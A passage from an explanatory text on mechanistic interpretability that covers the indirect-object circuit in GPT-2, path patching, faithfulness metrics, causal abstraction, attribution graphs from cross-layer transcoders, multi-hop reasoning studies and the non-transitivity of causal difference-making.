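| Previous Token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record its position |
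| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | the last word | read from the second "John" and steer the Name Movers away from that name |
| Name Mover | 3 | the last word | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | the last word | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | the last word | take over if the Name Movers stop working |

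Ordinary patching would not have been enough to find this structure. When we overwrite a head's output, every later component receives the change, so we learn that the head matters but not which later heads depend on it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced *path patching*, which tests the connection between a sender (one head) and a receiver (the logits, say, or an input to other heads):

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, and store all activations from both.
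2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's activation from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change can't travel through them.
3. Record what the receiver gets as its input in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. With the logits as the receiver, three heads in the last layers clearly pushed the output toward "Mary", and two pushed it away. The three heads, called Name Movers, attended mostly to "Mary". When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, each Name Mover put that name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

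Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". A head's *query* determines which earlier words it reads from, so they made the Name Movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-Inhibition heads. They then worked back two more steps, asking a new contrastive question at each, and reached the heads that detect the repeated name.

For path patching, the second prompt contained three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This removes the evidence about which name is repeated without adding evidence for "John", so the prompt is not a surrogate for "John". The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 prefers "Mary" to "John" rather than having no preference, which is a slightly different question from the one in the heading.

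### How much of the behaviour does the circuit explain?

Wang and colleagues then kept the circuit and replaced the activations of the model's other heads with their averages on sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's *faithfulness*.

A good score does not single out one circuit, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A smaller circuit, with no Negative or Backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and performance fell equally in both when the heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit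 difference. The full model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The study also set aside the feed-forward blocks, although the model fails at the task without those after the first layer.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examines the 87% figure. (This is Joseph Miller, not the Miller who defined contrastive causes.) Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of specific connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads. Replacing only the connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well over 100%. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores below 0%. Even within a single method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many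 individual sentences.

The replacement values also act partly as a foil. Averages over similar sentences preserve whatever those sentences share, including the fact that a name comes next, while zeros remove that information too. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers should use zeros if they want to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and averages if they take it for granted that a name comes next.

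Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the three-step procedure in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the usual sentence, so that both names occur twice and discarding repeated names leaves neither. GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" a logit 2.1 higher than the other name's.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit / model |
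|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The original circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain because of how it is tested. The circuit contains a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition but none from the second "Mary", so replacing everything outside the circuit hides the repetition of "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for these sentences, they found the same 26 heads with 10 or 20 extra connections. Later work has therefore confirmed the heads and most of their roles, but the simple procedure describes only sentences that repeat one name.

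### The second prompt decides which components appear

An experiment in the appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* varies the second prompt while the fact and foil stay the same. The original sentence is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues overwrote only the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, with values from several kinds of sentence (Alice and Bob stand for random names):

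| Sentence that supplies the activations | What differs about the repeated name | Logit difference, "Mary" − "John" |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob went …, Bob gave | which name it is | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary went …, Mary gave | it is "Mary" | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary went …, John gave | its first position | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice went …, Bob gave | its first position and which name it is | −1.96 |
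| When Mary and John went …, Mary gave | its first position, and it is "Mary" | −3.16 |

The heads evidently carry two pieces of information, the identity of the repeated name and the place where it first occurred. If *p* is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, and *n* is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for "Mary", the logit difference is roughly

2.31*p* + 0.99*n*

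Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. Changing only the order would have made the model switch to "John", but changing only the names would have had a modest effect. A researcher who tried only the second change would have concluded that these heads play a supporting role.

The choice of second prompt can also determine whether a component appears at all. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and patched individual heads, they found three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones, almost every version of the method found all three Name Movers. They explain this by saying that the first change traces which name the model should choose, and the second traces where it handles the names themselves. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026),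 a study of multiple-choice questions, also uses two kinds of second prompt, one that changes the letter of the right option and one that changes its content.

Adding noise can also give different results from changing the prompt. For facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, the middle feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL looked two to five times as important with noise as they did when the prompt named a different building. The larger figure may be right, but there is reason to distrust it. In the sentences about Mary and John, the Name Movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it after a change of name. Noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing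 the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend using a real second prompt, in effect a surrogate, whenever one is available.

### Different components or different mechanisms?

Even the order of the names in the original sentence can matter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence without patching, by finding what made each head attend where it did. The circuits grouped by name order in GPT-2 and by details of wording in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. Heads received systematically different information in different groups.

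A model can use the same mechanism for different kinds of sentence even when a search finds a different circuit for each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Five Pythia models repeated sequences of tokens that differed only in how common the tokens were. An automatic method, which removes connections one at a time if patching them has little effect, produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but a circuit's distinctive connections also helped on the other tokens, activations could be exchanged between the two kinds of input, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. Several routes through the network can do the same job, and small chance differences determine which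 of them the search keeps.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules used different components and found that the tests could distinguish them. Insensitive tests are therefore unlikely to explain the copying results, although they did not test individual features or word positions.

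Trying each circuit on the other kind of input helps show whether the two kinds use separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) runs this test on the order of names. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences like "When Mary and John went …, John gave" scored 0.87 on such sentences but only 0.54 when "John" came first. A circuit found on sentences with "John" first scored 0.94 on those and 0.93 on the original order. If the two orders used separate mechanisms, both circuits should have failed to transfer, so the results fit better with a single mechanism that the first circuit captured only in part.

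### How the choice of metric hides components

Zhang and Nanda also compared ways of measuring the change in output. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03. A head that works against "Mary" can lower this by at most 0.03, which is barely enough to stand out from the other heads, so measuring probability missed one of the two Negative Name Movers. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both. The logit difference detected both heads in each case because it has no lower limit.

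It also leaves out heads that raise the scores of all names equally, just as it left out "from" when both candidates ended in "-ing". A third measure compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary before and after the patch. It can be useful when there is no particular foil, but it mixes the answers to many contrastive questions.

### Testing a whole chain

Patching can show that a component carries something important without showing what it carries. Suppose we run the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", patch in a layer's activation from the Oakland version, and get "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The layer might represent the state or the finished answer. To distinguish these, we can take the activation from a prompt that changes the question as well as the city, such as "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is", whose answer is "Los Angeles". The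 patched model should still output "Sacramento" if the layer represents the state, but "Los Angeles" if it represents the answer.

| What the patched activation carries | Expected output on the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|
| the state | Sacramento |
| the relation | Houston |
| the finished answer | Los Angeles |
| nothing relevant | Austin |

"Sacramento" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so if the model outputs it, we have good evidence that the activation carries an intermediate step. But an activation that carried only the city would also produce "Sacramento", so we should repeat the test with a second prompt that names California but no city.

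This is an *interchange intervention*, and the theory behind it is *causal abstraction*. The researcher starts with a small causal model H, such as our two equations for state and output, and proposes that a variable Z in it corresponds to a component A of the network N. For an original prompt *b* and a second prompt *s*, the proposal predicts that

N(*b*, with A set to its value on *s*) = H(*b*, with Z set to its value on *s*)

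The share of prompt pairs for which this holds measures how well the proposal fits. Part of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) judged entries by whether changing the variable and changing the component had the same effect. The component can be a head or a layer, but Mueller notes that it can also be a set of directions within the activations, which researchers can search for or train a program to find.

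To test a whole chain, we find a counterpart for each of its variables and check every one. This is stricter than ordinary patching because the hypothesis must predict the exact output, including when nothing should change. For example, if we copy "Texas" from an El Paso prompt into the Dallas run, the answer should still be "Austin".

Causal abstraction also provides a way to test the causal model, which Miller's definition takes as given. In the toy model, ⟨Texas, California⟩ is a contrastive cause of "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". This explanation applies to a real network only if the toy model describes that network, and interchange interventions test whether it does.

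But a chain that succeeds on one set of prompts may fail on another. Discarding repeated names predicts GPT-2's answer when one name is repeated, but not when both are. Other chains may also fit the same prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Maxime Méloux and others, who listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several passed the usual tests at the same time.

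### "Able" rather than "unable"

Larger models and less mechanical tasks are harder to map in this detail. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied how LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B distinguish causation from antithesis, in which the outcome is the opposite of what one would expect. The models had to choose between two words:

- John studied hard, so he was *able* to pass the exam.
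- John studied hard, yet he was *unable* to pass the exam.

The models can't rely on "so" and "yet" alone, because other sentences reverse the pattern, as in "She breaks rules, so she was *unable* to join the team". The second prompt in each pair either swapped "so" and "yet" or negated the verb. Either change reverses the right answer, so the pair supplies a foil and a surrogate.

Replacing the attention output at "so" or "yet" in the early to middle layers could reverse LLaMA's answer. At the last word of the prompt, the same intervention worked in somewhat later layers. Replacing the whole state at the last word had little effect in the lower layers but reversed the answer at around layer 15. The feed-forward blocks had little effect. This suggests that the model computes the relation between the clauses near the conjunction, then moves the result to the last word and uses it there to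 determine the answer.

Bhattacharyya and Wein also conclude that the higher layers merely pass on the decision, so patches there can no longer reverse it. This may be true of attention outputs, but it can't be true of the whole state at the last word, because after the final layer that state alone determines the logits. Late patches at "so" or "yet" may fail simply because the last word has already received the information. The experiments are better evidence of where the two runs diverge than of what the later layers do.

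They also measured how far each layer's attention output pointed towards one answer. Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever answer was right, while layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". A constant push towards "able" helps to answer one of Miller's two questions, why the model chose "able" rather than "unable" in this sentence. It doesn't help with the other, why the model chose "able" here but "unable" in the other sentence, because the push was the same in both. Patching between the two sentences would miss this push, because it would replace it with an identical one.

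To map connections between components, Bhattacharyya and Wein used *attribution patching*, which estimates the result of each patch instead of performing it:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the original prompt) · gradient of the output measure

They compared the 1,000 most important connections under different conditions. With and without worked examples in the prompt, 51% of the connections were the same, but for verbs with a negative meaning the overlap was only 33.9%. They say the model might use different pathways for negative verbs. Given the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, the low overlap is weak evidence for this, and nobody has yet tested whether the connections found in one condition are enough for the other. The test set was also small, at 30 examples.

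### Models that predict their own patching results

Patching every component on every prompt takes a lot of computation, and few users could interpret the results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe the outcome of a patch in words. Each experiment used a pair of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The researchers copied an activation from the Rome run into a group of neighbouring layers in the Paris run, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then gave an explainer model the Paris prompt, the location of the patch and the activation itself, inserted as if it were a word. They trained the explainer to produce a description of the result, for example that the output would change to "Italy".

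The model under study was Qwen3-8B. The explainers were a copy of it with further training, a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-8B without that further training.

| Explainer | Whole answer correct | Predicts whether the output changes (F1 score) | Names the right output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 18.8% |

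(The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect.)

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The advantage of about 10 percentage points over Llama supports this, but Llama still reached 54.1%, so most of the skill probably doesn't depend on such access. Part of the advantage may also come from format. In another of their experiments, explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model under study, and a copy of that model starts with the closest possible match. The ordinary model, at 5.0%, could hardly ever report these facts about itself when asked.

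A correct prediction of this kind is a small contrastive explanation, because it describes what the model would have output if one internal state had been different. But the trained explainer was wrong about a third of the time, on simple factual sentences with an obvious foil. The explainer is also a copy of the model, and training has made it slightly different from the model it describes. Li and colleagues advise checking such predictions against real interventions when much depends on them.

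## Why did the computation pass through this intermediate step rather than another?

Once patching has shown that a layer carries the state, we can take that intermediate step as the fact to be explained. We can contrast it with three possible foils, each of which needs a different experiment.

| Question | Foil | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model represent the state at all? | no such step | remove "Texas" and see whether the answer changes |
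| Why Texas rather than California? | the same step with other content | replace "Texas" with "California" and see whether the answer becomes "Sacramento" |
| Why by way of the state rather than straight from the city? | the same answer by another route | block each route in turn and see which one the answer needs |

These experiments test how the step affected the answer. To find out what produced the step, we have to intervene earlier, for instance on "Dallas", and measure the change in "Texas". We need both kinds of evidence, because a network can compute "Texas" and then not use it.

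### Building a graph out of features

All of this requires finding "Texas" among thousands of numbers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic do this by training a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its units, called a feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the original outputs and penalises it for activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token.

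Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add whatever the transcoder missed as fixed error terms, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from each earlier one. The corrected version reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

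Features in this version affect each other in a simple way:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

input to *t* = sum of all edges that arrive at *t*

A feature becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold. The nodes of the attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits, and edges connect these nodes.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. Let A be a table of the edges' sizes, without their signs, scaled so that the edges arriving at each node add up to 1. Influence along paths of every length is then

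B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of it directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

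This ranking is not contrastive. Because it ignores signs, a feature that works against "Austin" can rank as high as one that supports it. It also combines the most probable outputs, so a feature that promotes state capitals in general can rank high without explaining why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by changing features in the original model. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The two models respond similarly one layer after a disturbance but diverge more in later layers, so short connections are more trustworthy than long chains.

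Freezing attention leaves a larger gap in the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From Dallas to Austin

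One of the successes was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features in its graph into groups with related meanings, which they call *supernodes*. The "Dallas" group excites the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group excites the "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the logit of "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group.

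They tested this by inhibiting one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. The Texas step therefore depends on the city, not the relation, as in the toy chain.

To test the foil "California", the researchers ran the Oakland prompt and recorded which features represented the state. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but some places that were not American states needed a stronger injection, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a computation about states.

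The swap is better evidence than removal alone. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that intervening on features almost always suppressed the answer, whether the features were labelled or random. A weaker answer may therefore reflect general damage, but random damage would hardly ever produce "Sacramento". Setting a feature to zero often changes too little, so Anthropic's researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. "Removal" is a misleading name for this, because it tests a foil in which the model has evidence against Texas rather than one with no Texas step.

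The graph also contains positive connections directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The model therefore appears to use both routes on this prompt, so the question "why by way of Texas rather than directly?" has a false premise. We can still ask how much each route contributed. The prompt still contained "Dallas" when the model answered "Sacramento", so the direct route was too weak to preserve "Austin" after the swap. But a strong injection might overwhelm a direct route that matters in normal operation, so this result does not measure how much that route normally contributes. Path patching, which tests a single connection, would be more suitable.

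The direct connections may also be partly a product of the method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoder could match the model's behaviour while representing a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. An early feature can write to every later layer, so the transcoder can use fewer active features by skipping the intermediate ones. If the same bias affected the Dallas graph, it would exaggerate the shortcut and hide the Texas step. The Texas step still appeared and passed a test in the original model, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the shortcut.

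### Where the alternative comes from

We can compare two features in much the same way as two logits. Since a feature's input is a sum of edges,

input to "Texas" − input to "California" = sum over *s* of: activation of *s* × (weight from *s* to "Texas" − weight from *s* to "California")

The following numbers are invented.

| Source | Texas | California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "state" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
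| "Dallas" | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| error term | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The contribution of "state" cancels out, as that of "from" did for "barking" and "crying". If each feature needs an input of 4 to become active, "California" stays inactive. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it would omit "California" and the −1 from "Dallas". Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph, but they have to already suspect that it matters.

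A second prompt can suggest which inactive features to add to a graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin. The known name suppressed a group of "can't answer" features that stayed active for the unknown one. A graph for Jordan alone would not show this group, although its inactivity is part of the reason the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs of prompts to be important in much future work.

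*DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar case in a model that generates images. One feature responds to the word "dog" and has many negative connections in the graph of a "cat" feature. The "dog" feature may keep cats out of pictures of dogs. If so, someone who wants to turn the dog into a cat may have to weaken whatever suppresses the "cat" feature as well as activate it.

Sometimes the network already represents the foil, the alternative that the question asks about. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the wording that led up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". The question "why rabbit rather than habit?" compares two candidates that were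 both active, so the researchers did not have to supply an alternative. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, obtain the alternative by editing the model and leaving the prompt alone. They alter the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and build graphs for the original and edited models with the same transcoder. Each feature at each position gets a score:

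δ = (activation after the edit − activation before) / larger of the two

A score of −1 means the feature disappeared, and 1 means it appeared. Features for the Louvre and the French Revolution disappeared, while features for Italy, ancient Rome and the popes appeared. The new features at the tower's name were in layers 7 to 10, within the range the edit rewrites.

Across 500 such edits, 94.4% of the features in the average new graph had "appeared", so the raw comparison is not very informative. The share fell to 14.0% when Friedman and Song discarded changes no larger than those on unrelated prompts. They then took the highest-ranked 5% of features that appeared and activated them in the unedited model. This raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. Their method had little or no advantage in lowering the old answer's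 logit.

An edit is also a less natural foil than a second prompt. The transcoder was trained on the original model, and after the edit it is noticeably less accurate on prompts about the edited fact. A few features changed in about a dozen unrelated edits, apparently in response to the editing procedure itself. Friedman and Song advise discounting these features.

Researchers can control the alternative more tightly with invented facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) studies chains of such facts and compares two questions whose intermediate entities differ at only one link. Real geography rarely allows this, since changing Texas to California also changes the capital.

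We can also ask about a hidden state without referring to the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that end at an internal concept, such as truthfulness, instead of at a token. Truthfulness and reasoning were the most closely related concepts in the study, but their graphs shared only a small minority of features. Subtracting one graph from the other would cancel very little, so a difference between two features will be easiest to interpret when they share many causes, as "Texas" and "California" probably do.

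### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two main routes at once. In one, features for "about 36 plus about 60" lead to an estimate of the sum, "about 92". In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5", and 95 is the only number that fits both results.

The last-digit route explains why the model output 95 rather than 94 or 96, and the size route explains why it output 95 rather than 45. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed these separate roles by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the feature for the combination of 6 and 9, its predictions spread over a range of about 5.

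In the Dallas case, either route leads to the same complete answer, so it makes sense to ask why the computation took one rather than the other. The addition needs both routes, so its natural foil is a different method, such as the one children learn, adding the last digits and carrying a 1. The graph shows which method the model used, but explaining why it learned that method would require looking at its training.

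Some computations that look like alternatives may be the same computation described in two ways. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. A joint review by several laboratories (opening essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath) says that attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables but not the helix. Ameisen and colleagues think that their features are largely coarse and fine versions of the trigonometric method. If they are right, the question "why a lookup table rather than trigonometry?" has no answer, because both describe the same computation.

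It is clear why a model took one route rather than another when something in the prompt switches it between them. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 27. Features for "4 + 5" push it towards outputting "9", which would be right if the expression ended there. They also feed a later step that uses the 9, and features that detect the type of expression favour this second use. The model passes the 9 on rather than outputting it because there is still a multiplication to do.

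The switch can fail. *Back Attention* (2025) compares two-step questions the model answered correctly with ones where it gave the intermediate entity as its answer, as if it had answered "Texas" to the Dallas prompt. In the failures, information about that entity reached the end of the prompt at around layer 28 and could trigger the second step only in layers 28 to 31. The same information also raised the intermediate entity's own score, which ended up higher than the correct answer's.

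### How often do models take both steps?

A single prompt cannot show how common either route is. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 kinds of two-step task, such as going from a film to its director to the director's year of birth. They gave the model ten worked examples followed by a new input, and didn't name the intermediate step, to avoid encouraging the two-step route.

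They looked for the intermediate answer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream before the last layer to show which tokens already score highest there. Their score is 1 divided by the intermediate answer's best rank across layers. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, they analysed the 12 tasks that had enough examples in which the model got both steps and the final answer right.

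In 82% of the examples, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer was usually almost absent or clearly visible. The English opposite nearly always appeared first when the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, but the director almost never appeared first when it had to give the birth year of a film's director.

A low score doesn't prove that the model skipped the step, since the model might represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't decode. However, a second decoding method and interventions on the intermediate answer both gave similar results. Across tasks, the score accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy, so accuracy reveals little about which route the model took.

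Khandelwal and Pavlick also suggest why a model takes one route rather than the other. For some tasks, adding the same vector to each input's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input as it enters the model) brings it close to the output vector of the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often the intermediate answer appeared, and the relation accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks. A contrastive explanation needs a difference like this between tasks in which the model takes the two steps and tasks in which it apparently doesn't. But this is a correlation over 12 tasks, and they did not change the embeddings to see whether the route would change.

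Experiments with models trained on invented facts give mixed results. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* found that models looked up one intermediate entity after another in successive layers, provided they had a great deal of training data. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that standard transformers tended to take shortcuts. After a small change to the training data, they could answer new combinations of facts, apparently still without working step by step. A correct answer to a new combination therefore doesn't establish that the model took both steps.

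Two-step reasoning about facts in the prompt seems harder for models to learn than two-step recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, told them who else was born in the same year as each, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy expected from guessing. The largest runs showed some advantage, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Much larger models may do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model takes two hidden steps just because a question has two steps.

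### What researchers decide by hand

The number of steps in a graph depends partly on the tool. On one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Whether these are seven steps or one depends on whether strengthening a signal counts as a step. A researcher can also define a step by its location. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to find where a small model had identified the intermediate entity, and treated the state at that position in layer 5 as the entity's representation.

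People also choose the labels, usually by reading texts that activate a feature. Ameisen and colleagues mislabeled features even for addition, where they could check every case. They thought a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5", because sums ending in 5 followed it in the texts. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, which is unrelated to its role in the graph. When they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

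Grouping features into supernodes reduces this problem but adds another judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping and found no method that covered every case they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* found some stability across graphs for five wordings of the same question, which shared more features than chance would predict. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

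The strength of an intervention is harder to defend. Researchers often activate the alternative features well above their usual level, try several ranges of layers, and report the range with the largest effect. So the swap shows that "California" can lead to "Sacramento" at some strength. To test whether the ordinary California signal is enough, we would have to inject it at its level on the Oakland prompt and report the result even if the model still output "Austin".

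## When does a contrast miss a cause or fail to carry along the chain?

In the toy chain, "Dallas" makes a difference to "Texas" and "Texas" makes a difference to "Austin", but it doesn't follow that "Dallas" makes a difference to "Austin". As Mueller points out, a cause can make a difference to an intermediate step, and that step to the output, without the cause making a difference to the output. Anyone who reads an attribution graph from the prompt to the output relies on this invalid kind of inference. Mueller adds that the usual experiments can miss a cause altogether if something else would have been enough to produce the effect without it. Philosophers have studied both problems with examples about hikers, dogs and assassins, which also help to show what goes wrong in a network.

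### The hiker and the boulder

A boulder breaks loose above a hiker, who sees it coming and ducks. The boulder passes overhead and the hiker survives. Without the boulder, the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking, the hiker would have died. But the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, since the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed in place. This example, from Ned Hall, shows that making a difference is not *transitive*, because each step in a chain can make a difference to the next without the first making a difference to the last.

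The simplest numerical case needs two equations:

B = A

y = B − A

Suppose that A is 1.

| Intervention | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set A to 0 and hold B at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose A raises y through B and directly lowers it by the same amount. Then changing A changes B, and changing B changes y, but changing A leaves y at 0. Something like this could happen in GPT-2, which has Name Mover heads that raise the score of the right name and Negative Name Movers that lower it. If one earlier head fed both kinds and their effects balanced, patching that head would leave the score unchanged.

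The last row of the table shows that A has a direct effect on y, which appears when we hold B fixed, as in path patching. Under the definition of actual cause given earlier, A = 1 is a cause of y = 0, since AC2 lets us hold B at its actual value. The boulder fails this test because the hiker still survives if we remove it and hold the ducking fixed. So when patching a component doesn't change the output, the component may have no influence, or it may have two influences that cancel.

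Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when a chain does carry. Suppose that B would have been different without A = a, and that y would have been different without B = b. Then A makes a difference to y exactly when there are alternative values a′, b′ and y′ such that

- setting A to a′ gives B the value b′,
- setting A to a′ and B to b′ gives the output y′, and
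- y′ differs from the actual output.

In the numerical case, setting A to 0 makes B equal to 0, and the two together give an output of 0, which is the output we already had. These conditions are exact, but checking them takes as much work as changing A and looking at the output. Halpern therefore adds a pair of conditions that we can check from the structure of the chain. Together they guarantee that it carries, though some chains carry without them:

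- For every value that B could take, some value of A would produce it.
- Every path from A to y goes through B.

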